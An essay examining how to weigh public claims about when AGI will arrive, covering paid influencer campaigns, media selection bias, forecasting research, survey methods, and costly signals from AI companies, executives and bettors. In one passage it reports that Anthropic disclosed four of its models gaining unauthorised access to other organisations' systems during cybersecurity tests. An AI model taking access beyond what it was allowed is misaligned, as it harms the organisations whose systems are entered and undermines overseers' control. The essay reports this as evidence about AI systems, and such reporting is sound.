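A sample script warned that China was "trying really hard to beat the US in AI" and could take American jobs. In an earlier phase of the campaign, Melissa Strahle, a lifestyle influencer with 1.4 million followers, posted a video praising American AI. She labelled it as an advertisement but didn't say who had paid for it, and she didn't respond to WIRED. Excerpts from the article in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), published by The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, show that the group had concentrated on left-leaning women who post about family life and now wanted political commentators as well.

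Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, defended the campaign as a way to reach "the broadest possible audience". He said that "dark money doomer groups" had spent millions on misinformation and that his side would answer them. The group says it has received $140 million in contributions and commitments, though much of that is for elections.

In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been taking money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers" and others defended selling Nvidia's chips to China. Radauskas (2026) covered the findings the next day in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*. The evidence is weaker than in WIRED's case, because most of the posts didn't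 mention a sponsor and the investigators had to infer one. But one post was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Industry money seems to have paid for both warnings about China and arguments for selling it chips.

Some investors suspect their opponents of the same thing. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* says the fund manager Gavin Baker told *All-In*, a podcast hosted by tech multimillionaires, that the Chinese Communist Party might be funding opposition to American data centres. WNYC found a lack of evidence for his suggestion.

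Safety organisations pay creators too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against unsafe AI, has funded 30 media projects and states on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month. That would buy 20 TikTok videos a month at Build American AI's rate. Channels it has supported include Siliconversations, which is listed in *What’s going on in video in AI Safety these days?*. A fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their output dealt with AI's effects on society, a topic that could include jobs as well as catastrophe.

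Abramovitch collected figures for individual channels. Rational Animations, which makes animated films, confirmed receiving about $4.4 million in grants. Rob Miles, the best-known maker of AI safety videos, had received roughly $300,000 over three years. A single video by 80,000 Hours cost about $126,000, including staff time. These sums mostly cover production costs, so they aren't profits. Some of Abramovitch's other numbers are in dispute. One creator objected that his costs were $8,000, not $24,000, and Abramovitch replied that he had deliberately counted unpaid work.

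Abramovitch proposes a formula for comparing channels that multiplies the minutes people spend watching by several measures of quality. One of these is how closely the message matches the donor's own values, from 1 for the message the donor most wants to spread to −1 for the opposite. Abramovitch calls this perhaps the most subjective part of the formula and invites others to insert their own values. But if a donor who believed AGI was near used this score to choose which channels to fund, a creator who concluded that AGI was far away could lose the grant, however good the videos were.

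ControlAI gets much larger audiences from paid collaborations than from its own channel. One YouTube collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of *SciShow*, Hank Green's science programme, drew 1.8 million. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, justifies the spending by citing a "massive awareness gap with the public". Green says he wants his viewers to hear a range of views on AI, and mentions unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with both critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He leans towards the view that "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he adds that he is a very optimistic person. The sponsored episode therefore did not mean that Green himself expects a catastrophe.

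## Allowing for voices the public debate leaves out

The public debate about AGI could mislead people even if no commentator exaggerated and no creator took a sponsor's money, because some sincere opinions reach an audience far more often than others.

Suppose there are 100 well-informed people. Twenty expect AGI within three years, 20 expect it decades from now, and 60 are unsure. Editors and podcast hosts like people with something definite to say, so each person in the two confident groups has a 30% chance of appearing, while each unsure person has a 5% chance. On average, the audience hears six people who say AGI is close, six who say it is far off and three who are unsure, so the unsure make up only 20% of the people heard, though they are 60% of the well-informed.

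Someone who listened to those 15 people would probably think that experts had split into two camps. A listener who knew the percentages could correct that impression by counting each confident speaker as about three people and each unsure speaker as 20. Nobody knows the real percentages, but if they are anything like these, an expert who publicly admits to being unsure represents more colleagues than one who names a date.

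In this example, both confident groups are equally likely to appear, so the audience hears too little uncertainty but isn't pushed towards an early or a late date. If the people who expect AGI in decades had only a 10% chance of appearing, the audience would hear six early voices, two late ones and three unsure ones. The early group, a fifth of informed people, would then supply more than half of the voices the public heard.

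### Fame and accuracy

Between 1984 and 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments in which 284 experts made 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. The experts with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than the less famous ones, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*.

Famous experts seem to claim too much. In *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock describes "boomsters", who gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and "doomsters", who gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time. Saying 65% for every rosy scenario would have given a Brier score of about 0.38, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time, which takes no expertise.

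Tetlock also sorted his experts into hedgehogs, who explain the world with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many ideas and concede points to their opponents. The foxes were more accurate, but the hedgehogs got more hits on Google. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), he imagines a producer choosing between two guests. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years. The other weighs the sources of instability against the forces that keep the monarchy in place, and concludes that probably not much will change. Most producers would book the first guest. Experts, the media and the public all benefit from this, so Tetlock suspects they are "locked in a symbiotic triangle" (quoted in Colvin, 2006, *Ditch the 'Experts'*).

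Fame is therefore a poor reason either to trust a forecast or to reject one. Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs are over-represented among the people who made the most far-sighted predictions of the previous 50 years, even though they are less accurate on average. The experts he studied also answered questions about governments and economies, where "no big change" is often a good bet, but it has been a bad one in AI lately. Todd found that superforecasters, who mostly think like foxes, underestimated recent AI progress by more than company leaders overestimated it.

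### Forecasters who gain by standing apart

Some forecasters may knowingly give up accuracy for publicity. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economic forecasters who all have the same information. Their employers pay them partly for accuracy, which helps the firm plan, and partly for being right when rivals are wrong, because the firm gets less newspaper publicity when other forecasters are right too.

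Suppose 100 forecasters agree that next year's growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance each of being 1% or 3%, and a 5% chance each of being 0% or 4%. If employers pay only for accuracy, all 100 will predict 2%. If employers pay only for publicity, 50 will predict 2%, 20 will predict 1%, 20 will predict 3%, five will predict 0%, and five will predict 4%. Nobody can gain by switching, because a forecaster at 2% has a 50% chance of winning one-fiftieth of the publicity and a forecaster at 4% has a 5% chance of winning one-fifth of it, so both expect the same share. A reader who saw forecasts from 0% to 4% would think the forecasters disagreed, although they all believe the same thing.

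When employers pay for both, the number of forecasters who choose a value is

n(x) = P f(x) / (k + r x²)

where x is the distance from the expected value, f(x) is the probability of that outcome, P is the value of the publicity, and r measures how much employers care about accuracy compared with publicity. The constant k makes the numbers add up to the total number of forecasters. A higher r reduces n(x) most where x is large, so forecasters bunch together when accuracy pays and spread out when fame pays.

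Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 predictions of US economic growth from 1976 to 1995. Industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed from the consensus, or average forecast, by 0.37 percentage points on average. Independent forecasters, who have to attract clients, differed by 0.82. The consensus was more accurate than 37 of the 38 firms with long enough records. Four firms beat it in the first half of the period and ten in the second, but none did so in both.

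The evidence that forecasters deliberately shaded their forecasts is indirect. Independent forecasters may have been overconfident or had worse information, and economists with unusual opinions may be more likely to start their own firms. The type of employer also explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts strayed from the consensus.

The model also assumes that the publicity goes to whoever turns out to be right, but nobody can yet be shown to be right about when AGI will arrive. Laster and colleagues mention an alternative that fits AGI better, the "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the desktop card index. A forecaster, sincere or cynical, becomes known as a permanent optimist or pessimist, and journalists call whenever they need that opinion, whether or not it has ever been right.

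The average of the economists' forecasts did well partly because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out. Averaging the dates that public figures give for AGI would work as well only if early and late dates were equally likely to be publicised, and the older evidence on AI suggests that early ones were more likely to be.

### Public predictions and surveys before the boom

AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, gave several reasons to expect predictions that AI will arrive soon to reach the public more often than predictions that it will arrive late. People who think AI will arrive in ten years are more worried or excited than people who think it will take a century, so they talk about it more, and publishers prefer alarming books. But people also tend to state opinions they think others don't share, which should bring very late dates into print as well as very early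 ones.

Even the way people record predictions can make forecasts look earlier overall than they are. Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. A MIRI collection of AI predictions included Kurzweil's side of the bet but not Kapor's. Or suppose that ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a researcher who collects predictions from the books will find five early dates and no late ones.

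AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys' median dates were roughly a decade later, with gaps ranging from nothing to about two decades. The comparison was rough and didn't control for most differences between the groups, and elsewhere AI Impacts put the gap at less than a decade.

Differences between professions were larger. Among public predictions made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI was 2033 for researchers working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers, according to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. The median was 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, but those two groups together included only 12 people.

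Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, found that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. She considered much the same explanations that could apply to Anthropic's staff today: overoptimism, better information and sorting. She tried to tell them apart by how the dates were distributed. For example, overoptimism might shorten everyone's forecast by the same proportion, while sorting would make AGI researchers look like the optimistic end of AI researchers in general. The data roughly fitted the patterns expected from all three, though she thought sorting almost certainly explained some of the gap.

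These comparisons show that public predictions were earlier than survey answers, not that they were less accurate. Adding ten years to every public forecast would have seemed prudent in 2015. If AGI arrives around 2033, that correction will have made readers' estimates worse.

### Casey Newton's two camps

A dispute about AI critics in December 2024 showed how a debate can leave out the views between two opposing camps. Casey Newton had just attended the Curve, a conference in Berkeley, when he wrote *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* for his technology newsletter, Platformer. He divided AI's critics into two main camps. He wrote that outsiders who post on social media and write newsletters think that "AI is fake and sucks", while people who build or study the technology think that it is "real and dangerous". Newton agreed with the insiders.

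He also wrote that nobody knew for sure whether language models would achieve superintelligence, but his essay had no separate camp for people who would have said the same. The conference may have influenced him, since by his own account it was somewhat one-sided. Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, went to the Curve the following October and also met many people who expected AGI soon and fewer who thought AI was useless. Lee thought AI was impressive and would improve, but that human-level intelligence wasn't very close. He found a similar view in an interview with Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who expected a "decade of agents" when the industry was promising a year of them.

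Newton's main example of an outsider was Gary Marcus. He associated Marcus with the view that superintelligence was unlikely to arrive "any time soon, if ever" and that language models would soon collapse as the market for NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, had. Marcus replied that he had always said AGI would come, "just not soon", and that he had told Newton so by email the day before. He expected language models to survive as one tool among many. He also thought unreliable AI could be very dangerous, for instance if an army used it to choose targets. Marcus therefore fit neither of the two camps, because he believed AI was both overrated and dangerous.

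Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, counted at least nine kinds of sceptic, with Marcus as a category of his own. They included cognitive scientists who doubt that language models can reason well, teachers who worry that students will stop thinking for themselves, and writers who want to protect human art. Only one group, which included Ed Zitron, came close to believing that AI was fake and sucked. When Riley asked Newton to name sceptics other than Marcus, Newton named only people from that group. Riley counts himself as a sceptic and admits that his list is incomplete, but at least one person on it, Willison (2024), agreed with his label.

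Little of Riley's list concerns when AGI will arrive, so it would be a mistake for a forecaster to count everyone on it as expecting a late date. A teacher can oppose chatbots in schools and still expect AGI in 2030. Many of the cognitive scientists on the list think AGI is achievable, but not just by making language models bigger.

### How the argument turned to motives

When people divide a debate into two camps, they tend to ask why anyone would join the other one. Newton's title suggested that sceptics took comfort in believing that AI would go away. Marcus replied that he had lost a great deal because of his scepticism and that few sceptics were known for comforting people. Newton admitted that Marcus didn't exactly say AI was fake, but complained that his arguments were "extremely useful" to people who did. Sound arguments can also be useful to people who are wrong, so this complaint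 doesn't show that Marcus's arguments are unsound.

Newton's critics then questioned his motives, and each side called the other intellectually dishonest. Marcus, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, accused him of cheerleading for optimists and quoted Zitron's charge that Newton repeats what Mark Zuckerberg wants him to in order to keep his access. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* accused him of "echoing industry talking points".

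Some of these accusations may be fair. People who dislike AI may well enjoy hearing that it will collapse, and technology reporters do need access to companies. But AGI timelines depended on whether models would keep improving as companies spent more on them, and neither Newton's need for sources nor Marcus's hate mail was evidence either way.

In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, the academic David Karpf, a sceptic who generally admires Newton's reporting, compared the two sides' mistakes. He conceded that sceptics had often refused to admit how fast AI was improving, but pointed out that enthusiasts had also been wrong, for example in expecting GPT-5 by the summer of 2024 and a quick end to chatbots' made-up answers. He thought wrong predictions deserved less forgiveness when they had more money and power behind them. That is a reasonable rule for deciding whom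 to hold to account, but for estimating when AGI will arrive, wrong predictions should count equally whoever made them.

Newton's essay got several important things right. ChatGPT already had 300 million weekly users, which is hard to explain if the technology is fake. Newton also noticed that some critics focused on what models couldn't do, such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", and showed little interest in what they could do. GPT-4 could answer questions from Marcus that earlier models had failed. Marcus suspected that developers had trained the newer models on his published examples, and said the models still failed on slight variations.

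Newton and Marcus were much closer on what to do than their quarrel suggested. Newton also urged everyone to plan for a world in which scaling kept working. Marcus agreed, writing that even a 5% chance of being wrong about diminishing returns would be reason enough to prepare immediately.

Progress since then has supported Newton's view that models would keep getting much better, but it hasn't settled Marcus's narrower claim about scaling. Marcus told Newton that if generative AI improved, it would probably be because developers had added something besides data and computing power. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by judging whether it reached the right answer. People disagree about whether that counts as something new or as more scaling.

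### Starting with people nobody chose for their fame

A reader can avoid much of this by starting with a sample that doesn't depend on who is famous or eager to speak. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed researchers who had recently published in any of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part in October 2023. Their combined answers gave machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, provided that science continued without major disruption.

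The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is less random. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's original 339 experts as "carefully chosen". But the institute asks its members for forecasts every month, whether or not they have anything striking to say.

The spread of individual answers in a survey matters as well as the average. An average date of 2047 could come from a thousand people who are unsure or from two confident camps. A narrow margin of error doesn't distinguish the two, because it mostly reflects how many people answered. Grace and colleagues say that their margin shrank between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, not because the researchers surveyed had come closer to agreement. The institute's panel gives better evidence, since its experts' median dates for a 25% and a 75% chance of AGI were 26 years apart, which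 suggests that many of them are individually unsure.

Surveys reveal little about why people are unsure, so it also helps to look for individuals who admit they are. They are easier to find where people answer questions, as in long interviews or the written comments that accompany forecasts, than where people have to volunteer an opinion. Anyone who knows an AI researcher can ask what range of years for AGI wouldn't surprise them. Unsure people aren't necessarily right. Some haven't thought much about the question, and a confident person may have better evidence. But someone who can explain what would change their mind in either direction is often more useful to hear from than another interview guest who predicts a date.

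Surveys have their own selection problem, because most people don't answer them. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives response rates of 21% for the 2016 version of Grace's survey and 17% for the 2022 version. If, among the 100 informed people in the earlier example, 30% of the confident ones answered a survey but only 10% of the unsure did, twelve confident people and six unsure people would reply, for a response rate of 18%. The unsure would then be a third of the sample, which is more than their 20% share of the media voices but well below their true share of 60%. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But such a check can only compare groups that the researchers can identify in advance, and they don't know the AGI timelines of people who never replied.

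A high response rate can also mislead. When Pew surveyed Americans for its comparison of experts and the public, 91% of those it sampled from its standing panel answered. But the rate was 3% after counting people who had declined to join the panel or had dropped out, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology*.

The wording of a question can change the answer by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and asked others for the probability of this by certain fixed years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. When they asked about automating every occupation, which sounds nearly the same as every task, the combined date moved from 2047 to 2116. These researchers are experts in AI but not necessarily in forecasting, and many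 had probably never had to put a number on the question before.

Survey answers also go out of date. In the summer of 2022, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. By October 2023, that date had moved to 2047. Three years and several generations of models later, they might well give a different answer again.

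## Finding statements and actions that cost the speaker something

Answering a survey takes a researcher a few minutes, so the answers are still cheap talk, even when the sample is fairer than the one in the media. Some speakers put more at stake by sending a costly signal, which is a statement or act that would be a large sacrifice for someone who did not believe what it implies. An engineer who takes half her pay in shares that will be valuable only if AGI arrives by 2030 believes she is giving up little if she expects AGI by then, and a lot if she doesn't. An executive who gives $10 million to a university has spent far more, but someone who thought AGI was a century away could have done the same.

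For each example, it helps to ask whether someone who didn't believe the claim would have done the same thing, and whether the example bears on when AGI will arrive or only on how dangerous it will be.

Even an act that does well on both questions shows only that the person is sincere. In October 1929 the economist Irving Fisher said that share prices had reached what looked like a permanently high plateau. He had put his own fortune into shares, partly with borrowed money, and lost it in the crash.

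### Anthropic's prospectus and its executives' interviews

A company going public in the United States must publish a prospectus, and investors can sue over false statements in it much more easily than over an executive's remarks on a podcast. If Anthropic's leaders exaggerate the pace of AI in public, we might expect them to be more cautious in the company's prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026.

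Anthropic's leaders give dates and odds in public. Jack Clark told Axios in May 2026 that there was at least a 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. In September Dario Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). He has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

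The passages of the prospectus that reporters quoted contain no such numbers. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's belief that AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", but "rapidly" could mean five years or 25. Anthropic also warned that its models might improve faster than its safety measures. These passages are vaguer than the interviews but no more sceptical. Lawyers would have wanted to remove any date, whether or not the executives believed it, because it could turn out to be wrong.

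Anthropic was more definite about the present, telling investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. Like other specific claims about current models, this deserves more weight than a forecast, though we can't tell from it how long the remaining steps to AGI will take.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the warnings the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. By Ortutay's count, they fill 93 of the document's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought Anthropic was playing the danger down. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) points out that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company,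 that advanced AI could threaten humanity, but did not mention that its chief executive puts the risk at 10% or more.

Both readings seem right, because the warnings are extreme beside those of other companies and mild beside what Anthropic's own leaders say elsewhere.

Mowshowitz also reads "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds better AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. That bears on the date more directly than the warnings do. A company that expected this to take 30 years probably wouldn't base its business plan on it, although investors in a fast-growing company also like to hear that its growth will lead to more growth.

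Anthropic has promised about $750 billion for computing, according to Mills, and some of the contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls. Executives who privately expected AI to stall would be reckless to sign such contracts. But the contracts could pay off if businesses keep buying more coding agents, so they are stronger evidence that Anthropic expects demand to grow quickly than that it expects AGI.

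### Why risk warnings are a poor test

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a false statement or important omission in the documents for a share sale, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But a company doesn't owe damages for warning of a disaster that never happens. Lawyers therefore add almost any risk they can think of, and a company loses little by warning of human extinction, even if its executives consider it far-fetched.

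The length of the warnings is a poor guide for the same reason. Mills reports 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta, but also 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose technology hardly anyone expects to cause human extinction.

The warnings don't seem to have driven investors away either. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their IPO price on the first day of trading, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). We can't tell what the price would have been without the warnings, and if the warnings work as marketing, they may even have raised it.

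Disclosures of past events are more useful. Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. US courts have sometimes found that a company misled investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it had occurred, so companies have a legal reason to report such events accurately. Such incidents are some evidence of what models can do now and how well Anthropic controls them, but little evidence of what models will be able to do by 2030.

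Anthropic couldn't rely on the 1995 law to protect forecasts in its prospectus, because this was its first share sale, but it still had some protection. Courts had already developed the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading. In Omnicare (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it proves wrong. A company can still be liable if it doesn't really hold the opinion, or if leaving out facts makes the opinion misleading.

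When Anthropic writes in its prospectus that it believes AI will rapidly transform the economy, it mainly risks legal trouble if it doesn't believe this or is hiding evidence against it. The statement is therefore better evidence of sincerity than the same words in an interview. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its later forecasts may qualify for the 1995 shield, which would make them less legally risky than those in the prospectus.

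### OpenAI's postponed listing

On September 11, 2026, Sam Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year and that doing so would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". Giving up a share sale that could value the company at $1 trillion sounds like a costly signal.

But OpenAI had other reasons to wait. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, says the New York Times reported in June that the company was leaning towards a delay. SpaceX's shares had jumped after its listing and then fallen quickly, and war with Iran was unsettling the markets. The public alarm Altman referred to came in September, so it can't be why OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, wondered whether Altman found it easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than about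 present concerns.

Anthropic's successful listing in November slightly weakens the explanation that markets were bad, because investors were willing to buy shares in an AI company. But Altman couldn't have known that in September, and OpenAI may have had weaknesses it didn't want to expose.

OpenAI has only postponed the sale and can still sell its shares in 2027, perhaps for more. Someone who expected AGI in 2028 might wait for a higher price, or might hurry to raise money for the final stage of development. Someone who doubted that AGI was near could easily have made the same decision to delay, so the decision is almost no evidence about timelines.

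In Randall (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, says that companies serious about slowing down would cancel their listings, stop adding computing power and stop training models. OpenAI had only postponed its listing.

### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies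 are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a much smaller figure. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. The group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. It expected more from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. That would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The group wants a much longer pause, so it has some reason to emphasise how little six weeks achieves.

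However, a signal's strength depends on what the sender gives up, and the two-to-three-day estimate measures the benefit to the world. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If releasing its next model late cost it 5% of one quarter's sales (the 5% is invented for illustration), it would lose $840 million. A delay can therefore be expensive for Anthropic even if it barely changes when AGI arrives.

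A sceptical company might have done the same thing for other reasons. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that American companies had become less worried about Chinese competitors catching up, so they would lose less by pausing. Amodei was also promoting new legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as showing that it believes in the rules he proposes, and a company that had made no sacrifice would be a less convincing advocate.

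Anthropic made the announcement after its listing had raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so the announcement couldn't lower the price it got for those shares. But Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did, and a month later Anthropic had slowed down at least slightly.

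Amodei writes that AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help. Someone who believed that would have a strong reason to improve alignment before the next model. But protecting a valuable model from thieves makes sense even if AGI is 30 years away, so the delay is better evidence that Anthropic worries about its models than that it expects AGI soon.

### Resignations and forgone shares

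Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, weeks before the company went public. Randall quotes him as accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Employees who leave normally keep the shares they have earned and lose the rest, so how much they give up depends on their contracts. Someone who doubted the accusation would have had little reason to leave in this way at that moment, though people also resign because they are exhausted, dislike their managers or want a public role.

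The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argues that Coxon's resignation can't have been a marketing stunt, because no bank arranging a $2 trillion listing would want such headlines. That seems right about Anthropic's motives, but we can't infer Coxon's from it.

Unlike most warnings, Coxon's had a deadline. He said that people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed there, put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. This was a statement against interest, a claim that works against what the speaker stands to gain, at least if his employer's share price matters to him. Hubinger must also give at least a 10% chance to AI being very powerful by 2036, because it couldn't kill everyone by then otherwise. But even the Forecasting Research Institute's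 median expert gave AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039, so Hubinger's number is compatible with quite a late median date for AGI. Amodei's 10% to 25% has no deadline, so we can't infer a date from it.

Daniel Kokotajlo took a clearer financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which put at risk shares worth about $1.7 million. He said this was at least 85% of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, so he didn't lose them, but he couldn't have counted on that when he decided.

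This is hard to explain as self-promotion, since he could have taken the money and still written about AI in general. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and someone who expected AGI in 2060 would have had less need to give up so much money in 2024 for the freedom to speak. So his refusal is some evidence that he sincerely expected AGI soon. In 2024 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. His median has since moved to 2030, though possibly for a slightly different milestone.

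Yann LeCun's criticism of language models while he worked at Meta is a partial equivalent on the sceptical side. It could have damaged his position there, although his fame probably protected him. When he left, he found investors for his own method, so he may have lost nothing by leaving.

The public also hears about some kinds of resignation more than others. Many of Anthropic's employees take extreme risks from AI seriously, and a few of them might resign in alarm in any given year. An engineer who leaves because AGI looks further away than expected will probably take another job without press coverage. A fair count would include everyone who left and their reasons.

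### Public bets on AI progress

A bet makes a wrong forecast cost the forecaster money, and it requires both sides to agree on what would count as being wrong. The odds also show how confident each side has to be to accept the bet.

At the end of 2024 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, bet Gary Marcus that AI could do at least eight of Marcus's ten tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. To expect to gain, Brundage has to think his chance of winning is more than about 91% (20,000 divided by 22,000), while Marcus needs only a little over 9%. Brundage therefore made a strong claim by betting, but Marcus could have accepted even if he thought he would probably lose. The bet is still open. Marcus says AI has done approximately none of the tasks so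 far, which seems harsh for at least one of them, turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Other public bets have smaller stakes or stranger terms. In 2002, Kapor and Kurzweil each staked $10,000, for charity, on a bet about the Turing test that also remains open. That is a trivial sum for two wealthy men over 27 years, so the bet is useful mainly for its careful rules.

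In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. Paying upfront is the obvious way to bet on doom, since nobody can collect afterwards, but it makes the bet work like a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. An ordinary loan wouldn't be repaid after the end of the world either, so anyone who could borrow at a lower rate would do better with one, however sure they were of doom. The bet mostly shows that Yudkowsky was willing to go on record. It also concerns danger as much as timing, because Caplan will win if AGI arrives in 2028 and everyone survives.

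At least one sceptic has already paid out on a bet about when AGI will arrive. In 2022 the forecaster Matthew Barnett publicly offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon, on conditions such as high scores on difficult tests. He conceded in March 2023, well before the deadline, because he thought he would very likely lose. Losing the bet doesn't mean AGI is near, but his willingness to pay early is a good reason to take his later forecasts seriously.

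An offer that nobody accepts is harder to interpret. Marcus offered Elon Musk a $1 million bet against Musk's prediction of smarter-than-human AI by the end of 2025, and Musk didn't take it. Musk is so rich that the money can't have deterred him, but he may simply have ignored a critic. Marcus also risked less than it seems if he expected Musk to ignore him.

Headlines can exaggerate the stakes too. In November 2025, news reports said the investor Michael Burry had bet $912 million against Palantir, an AI software company. Burry replied that the options had cost him $9.2 million. The bet was also on Palantir's share price, which could collapse even if AGI were two years away.

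### Whether bond yields reflect AGI soon

Bond investors have far more money at stake than any of these people, and most don't work for AI companies. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that interest rates should already be high if investors expect AGI soon, whether they think it will go well or badly.

If people expect to be much richer in 2035, they have less reason to save now, and borrowers have to offer more interest to attract their money. If people expect to be dead in 2035, they also have less reason to save. A simplified version of the standard formula is

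r = ρ + m + γg

where r is the yearly interest rate after inflation, ρ is how impatient people are, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth in what each person consumes, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and g is 2%. With no risk of extinction, the interest rate should be 3%. If people come to expect growth of 10% a year, it should rise to 11%. If they instead expect a 5% chance of extinction each year, it should rise to 8%.

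When the essay appeared, the US government could borrow for 30 years at only about 1.5% above inflation. Chow and his co-authors compared countries over time and found that higher inflation-adjusted long-term rates tended to come before faster growth, as the theory predicts. They concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years, or at least gave it a low probability. Anyone who disagreed could in principle profit by betting against long-term bonds. A 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end loses about a quarter of its price if its yield rises by one percentage point.

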